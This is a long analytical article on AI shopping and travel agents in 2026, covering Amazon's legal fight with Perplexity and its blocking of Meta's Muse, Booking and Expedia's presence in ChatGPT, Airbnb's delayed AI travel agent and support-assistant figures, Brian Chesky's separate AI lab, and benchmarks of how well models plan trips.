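Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, saying the ruling left great uncertainty about when a company is responsible for what its agent does, MLex reported. The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September.

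This was a narrow victory for Perplexity. The court judged only which side would probably win under the two anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. It left open claims that an agent breaks a website's terms of service. Cooley warns that developers face more risk if their agents do not route their traffic through the customer's computer.

That warning could matter for the assistants most likely to book travel. Muse uses a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, and ChatGPT Work uses a cloud browser on the web and on phones, so their requests to a hotel's website presumably come from machines the AI company runs. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app is set up more like Comet. The legal position might therefore depend on whether a traveller asks the same assistant to make a booking on a phone or on a laptop, though no court has decided this.

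On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and shoppers saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, and both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling rested on technical details, so correcting them could matter a great deal.

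Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said outside applications should respect a company's decision not to take part, and cited online travel agencies and airlines as an example of businesses that already work this way.

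The amended complaint of 21 September is the latest reported step. The appeals court's ruling stands, the case is back in the district court, and the contract question is undecided. For travellers, a more immediate risk than the legal one is losing access to the agent, as people who used Muse on Amazon did over a weekend. If a booking site cut off access between the booking and the trip, the guest would still have a room but would have to make any changes without the agent.

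### Errands and holidays

Chesky objects that a tool suited to booking a restaurant table is poorly suited to a trip people look forward to planning. OpenAI's and Meta's own examples give him some support. OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT Work to sign up for electricity and gas, renew a passport or make an appointment at the driving-licence office. Meta suggests that Muse could lower a bill or get more money for a used car. Few people do these things for pleasure, and it is fairly easy to tell when they are finished.

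But many holiday bookings are errands. For their night in Lisbon, the family need only a hotel with a lift, a short drive from the airport, and they will be gone by breakfast. They may not want to see forty options. A general assistant could be the better tool for that booking but a worse one for the house by the sea, where they will spend a week.

These assistants also rely less on text than they used to. On 7 October OpenAI began adding a feature it calls Intelligent UI to ChatGPT. It chooses a format to fit the question and can mix text with pictures, side-by-side comparisons and small interactive tools. AI Mode already displays hotels as a visual list, and Expedia's app puts maps into ChatGPT. The chatbot that Chesky criticised in May over photographs, sliders and maps has since changed a good deal, though the new screens may still be worse than Airbnb's for choosing a house.

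ChatGPT has had less success with group planning. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI stopped users from creating new group chats, which had seemed an easy answer to Chesky's "single player" complaint. In late September it introduced Pages, shared documents that several people can edit and comment on, each with their own ChatGPT. Pages is limited to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users, which excludes most families.

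A general assistant also needs listings to show on maps and in photographs, and Airbnb has been reluctant to supply its own. In October 2025 Chesky said he had not connected Airbnb to ChatGPT because OpenAI's tools were not "quite ready" (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). He gave technical reasons, chiefly the several steps Airbnb requires to verify a person's identity. He said an Airbnb app would have to be "almost self-contained" within ChatGPT and that one would probably come eventually, according to The Information.

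OpenAI's tools have moved closer to that description. Since 29 September 2026, companies have been able to include their own interactive panels and forms in plugins, the packages in which they now offer their apps in ChatGPT. Airbnb could in principle use these to show its photographs and map beside the conversation. If its identity checks can run there too, its remaining reasons for staying out of ChatGPT are commercial.

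## The case for selling through every assistant while building one's own

Booking.com and Expedia joined ChatGPT a year before Airbnb announced its planned agent. PhocusWire reported that both were among OpenAI's first partners when it launched apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025. Their parent companies, Booking Holdings and Expedia Group, also build AI tools for their own sites. Expedia Group owns Vrbo, a holiday-home rental site that competes directly with Airbnb.

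An online travel agency earns money when someone books, wherever that person started looking. If a family asks ChatGPT for a hotel in Lisbon, Expedia would like to supply the room. It would also like its own agent to help them if they open Expedia's app instead, and perhaps to sell them a boat trip as well.

### What Expedia and Booking have released

In November 2025 Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, named two priorities for the company's work with OpenAI. One was "answer engine optimization", or preparing a company's content so that AI assistants mention its brands and describe them accurately. The other was direct integrations, such as the app in ChatGPT. By February 2026 Expedia was working with "all the major platforms", Gorin said in PYMNTS's *Expedia Embraces Agentic Commerce to Fight Platform Disruption*.

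By early November, Expedia had also become a partner in Google's AI Mode, announced an integration with Meta's Muse, and begun testing OpenAI's new advertising products, according to PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* (2026). The Australian airline Qantas was the first partner to use Expedia's "agentic template", apparently a ready-made agent that other companies can adapt for their own customers.

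Expedia's own agents started with customer service, as Airbnb's did. Customer Experience Dive reported that in November 2025 its virtual agents were resolving more than half of inquiries. AI also summarized cases for human staff, which lowered the cost of service per transaction. A newer voice agent at Vrbo resolved more than 15% of incoming contacts in two months.

Expedia also has an agent that suggests activities. Travellers who used it were twice as likely to book an activity within seven days, but they may have been more likely to book anyway. Suppose 10% of people who already want a tour book one, compared with 5% of everyone else. If only the first group uses the agent, its users will book twice as often as other travellers even if the agent has no effect. Expedia would have to offer the agent to a random selection of travellers to find out how many bookings it adds.

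24/7 Wall St.'s *Booking Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) put the company's gross bookings for the quarter at roughly $54.5 billion, about twice Airbnb's. Booking.com began offering some American customers an AI trip planner in June 2023, and Priceline, another of the group's brands, introduced a chatbot called Penny the same year. PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026) describes the group's bet that the real value comes after an AI has told travellers where to go.

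| | Booking Holdings | Expedia Group | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights booked, third quarter of 2026 | 345 million | 115.7 million | 155 million, including seats on activities |
| Links with general assistants | App in ChatGPT | App in ChatGPT; partner in AI Mode; Muse integration announced | None announced |
| AI tools of its own | Trip planner; Penny at Priceline | Customer-service agents; Vrbo voice agent; activity agent | Support assistant; AI search features; planned agent due to start in the first half of 2027 |

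The quarterly results cannot show which strategy is better. Expedia's revenue of $4.9 billion was close to Airbnb's, and its adjusted operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) rose 17%, according to Hotelier News' *Expedia Group fatura US$ 4,9 bilhões no 3º tri, puxado pelo B2B* (2026). Booking's room nights grew 7%, but the company expected growth of only 1% to 3% in the fourth quarter because of weaker international travel and disruption in the Middle East. Changes of that size would hide the effect of a modest number of customers from ChatGPT.

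### Why a seller would want to be in every assistant

The simplest reason is to reach new customers. Someone who never opens Expedia's app may still ask ChatGPT for a hotel, and Expedia can then make a sale it would otherwise have missed.

There is little sign so far of this happening on a large scale. Expedia's traffic from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026 was small, though those visitors were keen to book. Gorin said agents were strongest at helping people discover places and that travellers still preferred to book with brands they trusted. EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026) reports a similar comment to CNBC, made more than a year after Expedia joined ChatGPT.

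A visitor's eagerness to book also doesn't show that the assistant brought Expedia a new customer. A parent who has discussed Lisbon with ChatGPT for half an hour may have chosen the dates and the neighbourhood, and is more likely to book than someone who has just typed "hotels Lisbon" into a search engine. But that parent might have used Expedia anyway. Expedia would need to know what share of these visitors would not have come without the assistant, which is difficult to measure.

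Another argument is that an assistant needs a large supply of rooms. Connecting to thousands of independent hotels one at a time would take years, while one agreement with Booking or Expedia brings in a very large number at once, with their prices and available dates. Muse, for example, launched with a way to book flights but not hotels. The planned integration with Expedia could fill much of that gap.

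It is hard for an assistant to do without large travel agencies altogether, but much easier to do without any one of them, because Booking.com and Expedia often sell the same hotel room. If an assistant already has one, adding the other may give its users little beyond an occasional lower price.

The agencies also expect to keep handling payment and customer service. They do in most current arrangements, because the traveller either moves to the seller's website or pays the seller through Google. The seller then has the guests' names and a way to contact them. If the booking goes well, it can try to persuade them to book directly in its own app next year, where its own agent can help.

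The strategy depends on travellers coming back directly. Expedia told investors in February that it was working with AI platforms and also offering services that bring travellers directly to its sites. An assistant is a useful source of new customers if they later return to Expedia directly, but if they go back to ChatGPT for every trip, Expedia will have to win them again each time.

### The risk of becoming an interchangeable supplier

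Fortune (2025) warned that Expedia and Booking could become "invisible pipes". Bookings would still pass through their systems, but travellers would deal with the assistant and might barely notice which company had supplied the room.

If Booking.com and Expedia both offer the hotel with a lift for the family's night in Lisbon at €140, the family will get the same room from either, so the assistant's choice of which one to show may decide who makes the sale. Each company then has a reason to pay for the better position or accept a smaller share of the €140. The hotel might also connect directly to the assistant, making both agencies unnecessary.

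Shares in Expedia, Booking and Airbnb fell in September 2026, the day after Meta made a deal to bring hotels to Muse, according to The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026). Airbnb had kept out of general assistants, so investors evidently did not think that staying out would protect it. By November, however, Booking's shares were rising sharply and analysts liked its AI work, as BFM Bourse's *Booking s'envole à Wall Street, l'IA séduit les analystes* reported. Share prices over a few weeks reflect investors' expectations, which can change before travellers' behaviour does.

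Gorin answers the "pipes" objection by saying that Expedia has dealt with powerful intermediaries before. "We've been working for years with Google and Bing", Gorin told Fortune, adding that the task now was to deepen such partnerships. The point is fair, since travel agencies survived a period when a large share of holidays began on Google, though they did so partly by spending heavily on search advertising. Expedia's test of OpenAI's advertising products suggests that companies running AI assistants could charge for prominence in the same way.

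Expedia's results suggest that being an invisible supplier can be a good business. Part of the group already supplies rooms and technology to other businesses, such as airlines and banks, which sell travel under their own names. Many people who book through them have no reason to know that Expedia is involved. *Hotelier News* credits this business-to-business work with driving Expedia's third-quarter results.

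The terms may not be as good with OpenAI, Google or Meta. An airline that wants to add hotels to its website needs a supplier's technology and staff, which it cannot easily replace with its own. The largest AI companies can write their own software and could make several suppliers compete for their business. Expedia's reply also works better for Expedia than for Airbnb, which has built its business around guests who choose it by name.

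Booking and Expedia also both argue that selling a room involves work that companies offering AI assistants may not want, such as taking payment, dealing with hotels that lose reservations and refunding guests whose flights never left. This work gives the agencies a reason to exist even if an assistant does the planning, but doesn't guarantee them a high price for it, because both can offer the same service.

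### Why Airbnb can afford to wait

Airbnb has reason to feel less pressure, because its homes are harder to find elsewhere and most of its visitors arrive without Airbnb paying for them.

Chesky made the first argument on Airbnb's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), saying that most of the company's homes, services and experiences are "one of a kind". If the owner of a fisherman's cottage in the Algarve lists it only on Airbnb, ChatGPT cannot offer it through Expedia.

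However, the owner of a unique home can also list it on Vrbo and Booking.com, using software to keep the calendars synchronized. Chesky did not say what share of Airbnb's homes are listed only there, and that share matters more to Airbnb's bargaining position than how unusual the homes are.

A home listed only on Airbnb may still have a good substitute elsewhere. The family wants a step-free house near a beach for less than €2,100 and has no attachment to a particular one. If an assistant finds three suitable houses on Vrbo, the family may book one without learning that Airbnb had a nicer one. Airbnb's position is strongest when people already know they want an Airbnb, or when they have unusual requirements that few other homes meet.

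Airbnb could lose exclusive homes by staying out of other companies' assistants. If those assistants began to send many guests to Vrbo and Booking.com, an owner with empty weeks in June would have a good reason to list there too.

The second advantage is traffic. In November 2025 Chesky said 90% of Airbnb's traffic was direct or unpaid, so the company depends less than many sellers on buying visitors. But "unpaid" traffic can include people who click an ordinary Google result. Some of them could start asking an assistant instead, and Airbnb can't assume that the assistant will send them to Airbnb.

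Airbnb also wants new customers. Chesky said that for every person who stays in an Airbnb, about nine stay in a hotel, and that many of them would be willing to stay in a home. A general assistant would be an obvious place to reach them, since a family asking for "somewhere to stay in Lisbon" could see a hotel and a flat in the same answer.

Yet Chesky has turned down that kind of display before. Airbnb refused to join Google's hotel search because the results showed its homes beside hotels as though the two were interchangeable, and Chesky did not want to teach people to see homes that way. This caution protects Airbnb's brand but loses the company some of the people it most wants to win over.

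### How Airbnb's position has changed

Airbnb's leaders have never ruled out joining a general assistant, but their reasons for waiting have changed.

In October 2025, when Booking.com and Expedia appeared in ChatGPT, Chesky gave mostly technical reasons for staying out, such as Airbnb's identity checks.

Two weeks later, on the November 2025 earnings call, a JPMorgan analyst asked why Airbnb had been absent from the launch. Chesky again said that the integration wasn't ready and that the apps had been hard for users to find. He added that Airbnb did not want to become a "data layer", meaning a database that another company displays in its own product however it chooses. He said any integration would have to be custom-made and well developed, and make clear how Airbnb differed from a hotel site.

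Chesky was otherwise quite open to the idea. When another analyst asked whether Airbnb's listings would only ever be available through its own search, he said Airbnb would probably appear in many other apps eventually and would decide case by case, depending partly on "which type of inventory" was involved. As a compromise, Airbnb could supply hotels or activities to an assistant and keep homes for its own app. Hotels are already sold elsewhere. Activities may be a good way to reach new customers, since almost half of the people who booked an Airbnb experience in that quarter had no Airbnb stay.

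By early 2026 Airbnb had some evidence in favour of selling through outside assistants, because visitors from chatbots booked at a high rate. AltexSoft's *Airbnb Is Building an AI Agent to Preserve Customer Traffic* explains that the company's leaders also saw a threat, because people who ask an AI tool for travel ideas might never reach Airbnb. That threat gave Airbnb a reason to build its own assistant as well.

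Airbnb chose to build its own agent first. Chesky outlined the agent in interviews in September and October 2026, before the formal announcement. On the November call, he concluded that general-purpose agents are not the best fit for planning a trip, which "is why we are building our own AI agent" (Сизов, 2026, *Airbnb запускає туристичного агента зі штучним інтелектом у першій половині 2027 року*).

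OpenAI already lets companies design their own panels for ChatGPT, and it could accommodate Airbnb's identity checks, but it can do little to satisfy a partner who thinks people should plan their holidays somewhere else. ChatGPT would still determine when even a well-designed Airbnb panel appeared and which competitors appeared beside it.

Chesky's remarks about common protocols on the same November call leave open another possibility. Links that bring other companies' services into Airbnb's agent could also let ChatGPT or Gemini send requests to Airbnb's listings. Airbnb has not said it will allow this, and it could easily bring outside services into its own agent without doing so.

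As of November 2026, Airbnb does not appear to have an official app or connector in any general assistant, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse. Assistants can still recommend Airbnb and send people to its website, as ChatGPT already does. Some can also try to operate the site through a browser, but without Airbnb's cooperation they risk being blocked, as Muse was by Amazon.

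## What Airbnb has promised and delivered since 2023

Airbnb has chosen to build its own agent before joining anyone else's, so a lot depends on how well it builds AI products. Chesky has talked about an AI travel agent since November 2023. In the three years since, Airbnb has released a customer-service assistant and several smaller AI search features, but not the agent.

| Promise | When Airbnb made it | Position in November 2026 |
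|---|---|---|
| An "AI travel agent" that gets to know each guest | November 2023, with no date | Release due to begin in the first half of 2027 |
| AI for customer service first, then for planning and booking | August 2025 | Customer service is running; planning and booking are still to come |
| The support assistant in countries outside North America | February 2026, for later that year | Works in more than 50 languages |
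| A more natural way to search | February 2026, with no date | Still in testing in August; some features now available |
| Side-by-side AI comparison of homes | August 2026, for later that year | Available |
| Spoken AI support by phone | August 2026, to begin later that year | Still due |

Airbnb has largely kept the promises it set dates for. Its larger promise, the AI travel agent, had no date until this autumn, so Airbnb had no deadline to meet.

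### From GamePlanner.AI to customer service

In November 2023 Airbnb bought GamePlanner.AI, a secretive start-up with 12 employees, for a reported $200 million. Lev-Ram (2023) noted in *Brian Chesky*, an interview for Fortune, that this was Airbnb's first acquisition as a public company. Adam Cheyer, one of the start-up's founders, had co-founded Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought.

Chesky told Lev-Ram that the "Holy Grail" was an agent that understood who a guest was, instead of only asking where and when they wanted to go. To create one, he said, Airbnb would build fuller customer profiles, train an AI system on customer-service data, and eventually bring that knowledge into search.

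Airbnb has roughly followed that plan. In August 2025 Chesky told analysts that the company was "starting with customer service" and that travel planning would follow, Lichtenberg reported. He described an assistant that would know which reservation a guest wanted to cancel, cancel it, and then help the guest plan and book the next trip. Today's support assistant is meant to handle the cancellation, and the planned agent would take over for the next trip.

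Outsiders can't easily tell what the GamePlanner.AI purchase contributed. The work of twelve people can be hard to identify in a large engineering department, and when Chesky describes the support assistant, he emphasizes the records it learned from.

Airbnb expanded its promise in February 2026, when Chesky said on the company's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that it was building an app that "doesn't just search for you, it knows you" and would help guests plan their entire trip. He outlined the agent in interviews in September and October, and Airbnb gave investors the 2027 release window in November.

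### AI search and home comparison

AI search is closer to trip planning than customer service is, so its progress is a better guide to the planned agent. Airbnb's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described early tests in which guests could describe what they wanted more naturally and ask questions about a listing and its location.

Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb and AI*, written for holiday-let managers, gave an example of such a request: a cabin near a lake, for under $200, with good reviews from solo travellers. A price filter can handle the $200. The condition about solo travellers is harder, because the software has to work out from the reviews which guests travelled alone and whether they liked the place. The blog described this kind of search as not ready and gave 2027 as the more likely date.

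Airbnb was still testing AI search on 20 August, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). By mid-November, guests could use voice search and suggested filters, which Slate listed among Airbnb's existing features. These are useful parts of AI search, but they do not yet give guests an agent that can work through a request in several steps.

Airbnb delivered home comparison faster. On its August earnings call, Airbnb (2026) promised a tool for comparing homes side by side before the end of the year. About three months later, Slate included one in its list of existing features. Of the promised features that Airbnb has delivered on time, this is the closest to a planning tool. It is also fairly easy to build, since the guest has already found the homes.

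Airbnb has published little about how well these features work. Chesky said on a call in August that better search and discovery was "meaningfully improving conversion", meaning that a larger share of visitors booked. He gave no percentage, and Airbnb was also changing its sign-up, checkout and payment pages in the same period. He said on the call that no single product explained the company's results.

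Airbnb has a good record of making many small improvements. In February Chesky described Project Y, a small team that set out to make homes easier to find and book. The team began with better search filters and minor changes to the booking pages, and later redesigned the whole checkout. Chesky credited the team's hundreds of changes with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue in 2025.

That way of working suits a booking site, where a company can test one change at a time and keep whatever raises bookings. It may suit an agent less well, because a better checkout page will not help if the agent misreads the dates at the start of a conversation. Still, a first version made largely from existing tools would let Airbnb use the method it is good at.

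### How the support assistant works

Airbnb has disclosed little about the support assistant's design. In August 2025 Chesky said it used 13 specialised models trained on tens of thousands of customer interactions. Six months later he described an agent trained on millions of support interactions. Airbnb may have added much more data in between, or the two figures may refer to different parts of the system.

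AI systems often divide a job among specialised models. One might identify the problem, another find the relevant policy and a third write the reply. Airbnb has not explained how its 13 models share the work, so the example below shows how such systems generally handle a request.

Suppose the family going to Portugal has to cancel because the grandmother is in hospital. A parent writes, "We can't come in June any more, can we get our money back?" The account also has a booking for a weekend in Porto in September. The assistant has to work out that the parent means the house in June, then look up the check-in date, the time of booking and the host's cancellation policy in Airbnb's records.

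Two rules that Airbnb introduced in October 2025 could apply. Under the "Limited" policy, which hosts can choose, guests can cancel without charge up to 14 days before check-in. The other rule lets guests cancel for a refund within 24 hours of confirmation if they book more than a week ahead and the stay is shorter than 28 days.

If check-in is on 13 June and the parent writes on 28 May, 16 days are left and the family gets its money back. If the parent writes on 1 June, only 12 days are left and the free cancellation period under the host's policy is over. But if the family booked the house on the evening of 31 May and the parent writes the next morning, the 24-hour rule applies and they can still get a refund.

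The language model is useful for understanding the message and explaining the answer. Ordinary code should compare the dates, for the same reason it should add up the price of a stay. The assistant can then state the refund, ask the parent to confirm, and cancel the booking once they do. If the parent is outside both periods and asks for an exception because of the illness, a person should probably decide.

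### What the support figures measure

Airbnb has reported a figure for the assistant's success five times since August 2025. The percentages are not all shares of the same thing, so they do not form a single series.

| Reported | Figure | What it is a share of | Support cost per booking, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 15% less need for a human | Nothing: it is a fall from an earlier level | No figure |
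| February 2026 | About a third handled without a human | Issues that users raised by messaging the assistant, in the US, Canada and Mexico | No figure |
| May 2026 | Over 40% | Issues from guests who contacted support through the assistant | Down about 10% |
| August 2026 | Nearly 45% | Issues that started with the assistant | Down about 16% |
| November 2026 | About 40% | Customer-service issues, perhaps including those that started elsewhere | Down more than 17% |

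The 15% figure cannot be compared directly with the others because, without the starting level, it does not show what share of issues the software was resolving. A 15% reduction would leave people handling 68 of every 100 issues if they had previously handled 80, or 85 if they had handled all 100.

The next three figures are easier to compare. In May Airbnb described "over 40%" as a rise from roughly a third in the last quarter of 2025, and it used very similar wording in August. But the assistant's users changed over those months. In February it served people in three countries who wrote in English, French or Spanish, and by August it worked in more than 50 languages. The rising success rate is more impressive if the new users brought harder problems, but Airbnb has not published results by language or country.

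Press reports often dropped the limit on which issues count. *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026) described the February figure as around a third of support tickets in North America, and PYMNTS described the August figure as nearly 45% of customer inquiries. Chesky encouraged the broader reading in February by referring to "a third of the support issues" without stating the limit. But Airbnb had not extended the assistant to phone calls, so a guest who called because they were locked out would presumably not have been counted.

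The difference can be large. For example, if 700 of 1,000 issues start with the assistant and the rest start by phone or in some other way, an assistant that resolves 45% of its 700 resolves 315, or 31.5% of the total.

For November, 凤凰网 reports that the assistant resolved about 40% of customer-service issues, without saying where those issues began. If Airbnb used the same measure as in August, the assistant's success rate fell by almost five percentage points. That could happen in a summer quarter, when more guests are mid-stay and need help with a broken boiler or a missing key rather than a refund. If the figure covers all issues, the assistant has improved a good deal, and in the imaginary case it would now resolve 400 of the 1,000 issues, or 57% of the 700 that start with it. The published wording fits both readings, so the figure doesn't show whether the success rate fell or kept rising.

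"Resolved without a human" also doesn't necessarily mean the guest was happy. A guest who gives up and closes the chat might look the same in the records as one who got a refund. Airbnb says the assistant settles issues much faster than before, but it does not appear to have published how often guests come back with the same problem.

The cost figures are better evidence that something has improved, although Chesky said in August that the assistant was responsible "in part". Airbnb had other reasons to expect lower costs. Fewer people contacted customer service because of its new cancellation rules, according to the February letter. Airbnb had also removed more than 550,000 listings since 2023 under a system for improving quality, and customers reported problems at a lower rate in 2025 than in 2024.

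Support cost per booking is the number of contacts per booking multiplied by the cost of each contact. In a hypothetical case where contacts per booking fell by 8% and the cost of each fell by 10%, support cost per booking would fall by 17.2%, about what Airbnb reported in November. AI therefore need not account for the whole 17% saving.

### From customer service to trip planning

The support assistant shows that Airbnb can run an AI system for a very large number of customers, in many languages, with access to real bookings. The planned agent will need all of that, and it will also need to identify each guest and their existing bookings.

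But the percentages cannot predict how well the agent will plan a trip. A refund request usually concerns one booking and has an answer in Airbnb's rules. A family choosing between a house near the beach and a larger one inland may not know what it wants, and no rule gives the answer. Airbnb can check within days whether a refund was correct, but it might not learn for months that the agent recommended the wrong town, if the family tells it at all.

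The support assistant can also pass issues to human staff, and even at its best reported rate, more than half of the issues that began with it needed a person. A planning agent that handed over half its conversations would be expensive to run, and Airbnb has not said that human travel advisers will be available. But a failed search does less harm than a failed refund, since the guest can go back to the ordinary search page.

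Airbnb could publish more useful evidence before the launch, such as how often AI search returned homes that met every condition in a request, or whether guests who used it cancelled less often.

### The charge that Airbnb is late

Two days after the November announcement, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbnb Plans Its Own AI Travel Agent, but Not Until 2027* (2026) warned that Airbnb was losing ground to Expedia, Booking and Google, which already had AI tools for travel. It argued that the company that helps people plan a trip tends to get the booking, and that travellers would get used to other companies' tools while they waited for Airbnb's.

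The article wrongly put the launch "more than a year" away. On 5 November 2026, Airbnb announced a launch in the first half of 2027, so even a release on the last possible day, 30 June, would come less than eight months later.

The case that Airbnb is late is stronger if the count starts in June 2023. Booking.com began offering its AI trip planner that month, five months before Chesky described an AI travel agent as the Holy Grail. If Airbnb releases its agent in spring 2027, it will be almost four years behind Booking.com's first attempt. Skift's *Chesky Disses Rivals’ Chatbots* had already suggested in February that Chesky would do better to admit, "We are behind in our AI development", and say he was confident of catching up.

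Chesky has replied that Airbnb took an "intentional path" by starting with customer support instead of rushing out a chatbot. In February he also said the company had spent several years rebuilding its technology and app because it had outgrown the original design. He similarly spoke in 2023 of the need to fix Airbnb's "foundation".

The reply is a better explanation of the order in which Airbnb did things than of how long they took. A company with Airbnb's profits could have worked on support and planning at the same time. Chesky has also sounded more urgent at times. In August 2025 he told analysts that AI apps would quickly become dominant and that Airbnb would have to become one.

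So far, though, Airbnb does not seem to have lost many bookings because of the delay. Its bookings grew faster than Booking's in the third quarter of 2026, and even Expedia, which sells through several assistants, has seen little change in how people book. Waiting also had an advantage, because language models improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that a company that built a planner in 2023 has probably had to rebuild much of it. The delay will matter more if travellers start using assistants for most of their planning, because Airbnb would then be asking them to give up the assistants they were used to.

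Airbnb says it now builds products much faster. In May it reported that engineers wrote nearly 60% of their code with help from AI. In August Chesky said the time from concept to launch had fallen by as much as 60% on some important projects. Grocery delivery took eight or nine months to develop, he said, while airport pickups took about six weeks. In the third quarter, Airbnb released more than 50 products and features, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网).

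These figures make the 2027 date more believable, but a new button counts as much in them as a new service. Airport pickups may also have been quicker to deliver because the team could reuse what it had built for groceries. The support assistant is the only earlier product of that kind for the agent.

### Who builds the technology

In 2023 Chesky told Lev-Ram, "we're not going to be developing large language models". He said Airbnb could instead lead in "applied AI", by which he meant products that use models developed elsewhere. He took a similar position in February 2026, when he told investors that Airbnb would grow without spending billions of dollars and was not building data centres.

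This is consistent with his description of a custom support agent, because a company can take another firm's model and train it further on its own examples, a process called fine-tuning. The original model already handles language well, and the extra examples teach it, for instance, how Airbnb usually settles a dispute about a broken shower. Airbnb has not said whether it built all 13 of its support models this way.

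Using other firms' models keeps costs down and lets Airbnb switch when a better one appears, but Booking and Expedia can often buy the same model. Airbnb's advantage would then have to come from its listings, its records of past stays and the design of the agent's screens. Ali (2026), in *Why Chesky Is Building His AI Lab Outside Airbnb*, described Airbnb's strategy as winning through what it does with "commodity models". If Airbnb buys from OpenAI or Google, it would also be paying a company whose assistant competes to plan the same trips.

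Technology chief Ahmad Al-Dahle leads this work. He spent 16 years at Apple before leading the Meta team that built Llama, a family of language models. Chesky praised his ability to combine technology on a huge scale with good design. The support assistant was already resolving about a third of the issues it received when Al-Dahle arrived, so the planned agent will be a better test of his contribution.

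### Chesky's separate AI lab

Chesky is now also backing an AI lab to do the kind of work that he said Airbnb would avoid. Bloomberg broke the news on 4 June in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to start a new AI company* (Ghaffary, Ludlow and Lung, 2026). *Airbnb’s Brian Chesky Is Creating an AI Lab* (Schaal, 2026) reported that the lab planned to develop AI models, possibly with a focus on "user interaction and design". A source told Schaal that Chesky did not intend to be its chief executive.

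Reports differ on who is funding the lab. In June, Ali wrote that the money would come from Chesky and outside investors. In November, The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup* reported that Chesky had so far funded it himself and planned to continue.

The agreement Airbnb disclosed in November is a related-party transaction because Chesky both runs Airbnb and controls the lab. The lab paid Airbnb $7.1 million, partly for intellectual property, and Airbnb also got a technology licence and an option to invest. A committee of independent directors approved the terms.

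This arrangement could be good for Airbnb's shareholders. Training new models is expensive and often fails, and Chesky will bear most of the loss if this lab fails. If it succeeds, Airbnb can use some of the results and buy a stake. Ali's explanation is less flattering but consistent with this. According to Ali, Chesky saw investors punish Meta for its metaverse spending, so he put his own expensive bet where Airbnb's investors would not see it in the accounts.

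The less favourable reading is that Chesky and Al-Dahle, who also works for the lab and owns a stake in it, have interests in both Airbnb and the lab. If one of them has a good idea for an AI interface, he could develop it at Airbnb, where the shareholders would own it, or at the lab, where he may gain more personally. Airbnb could end up paying for technology that grew out of its own work. Schaal also asked whether the lab was an admission that Airbnb's own AI development had not been good enough.

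The filing partly addresses this concern by stating that the two executives' roles at the lab "do not change their duties and responsibilities to Airbnb", Dina reported. The committee's approval safeguards the terms of the deal, but it gives less protection in the many later decisions about how the two men spend their time and where a new project should go, because directors will not see most of those decisions.

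The $7.1 million payment equals about eight hours of Airbnb's profit at its third-quarter rate. Whether such a small price is reassuring or worrying depends on how valuable the intellectual property was. The reports do not describe what Airbnb sold, how the committee valued it, or whether the lab may license the same technology to Booking or Expedia.

The conflict would be more serious if the lab worked on interfaces, as it was reportedly considering, because Airbnb argues that its interface will make its agent better than a chatbot. If the lab invents a much better way to plan a trip on a screen, Airbnb's advantage will depend on a licence from a company that Airbnb's chief executive controls.

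This probably matters less for the first release. The companies signed their agreement in November, and Airbnb could offer the agent as early as January. Unless the lab was much further along than reports suggest, the first version will most likely run on another firm's model, with screens that Airbnb's own teams designed.

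## Whether AI agents can plan a whole trip correctly

If the planned agent runs on another firm's model, tests of the leading models give some idea of how well it could plan. In two demanding tests from 2026, the best models planned a trip without a mistake in 62% and 46% of cases. In a third test, the strongest model got basics such as dates, budgets and hotels right at least 95% of the time. AI companies have since released models that these tests do not cover.

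### Why a trip is hard to plan

The parts of a trip depend on one another. Suppose the family's cheapest flights from Boston to Lisbon arrive on 13 June and cost €3,300 for five people, but the step-free house they want costs €2,450 that week. If they travel a week earlier, the flights cost €3,500 and the house €2,050. An agent that picks the cheapest flights first will spend €5,750, while one that compares whole trips will spend €5,550.

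The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 23 possible arrival dates, eight houses and ten flights, there are 1,840 combinations, even without restaurants. The family also wants to visit a museum that is an hour's drive from the house and closed on Mondays, without missing the children's afternoon nap, but the grandmother would rather stay by the sea. An agent can show what the family would give up with each choice, but no calculation can settle the disagreement.

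The family's request leaves out some important facts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepPlanning* that agents were worse at noticing unstated facts, such as a nearly full flight or a closed attraction, than at following explicit requests.

Prices and availability can also change while the agent works. Another guest might book the house it found while it spends ten minutes comparing flights. A careful agent would check prices and availability again just before paying, and would not buy non-refundable flights until it knew the family could get the house. The planning tests below use fixed data, so they do not measure how well agents handle these changes.

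### How errors add up

If planning a trip takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of a faultless plan is 0.98 to the 20th power, or 67%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.5% raises that chance to 90%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. In practice, errors often cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measured how consistently models answer the same question over four tries. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, was right on 93.4% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have answered correctly all four times on 76% of questions, but it did so on 91.5% because it mostly failed on the same questions each time.

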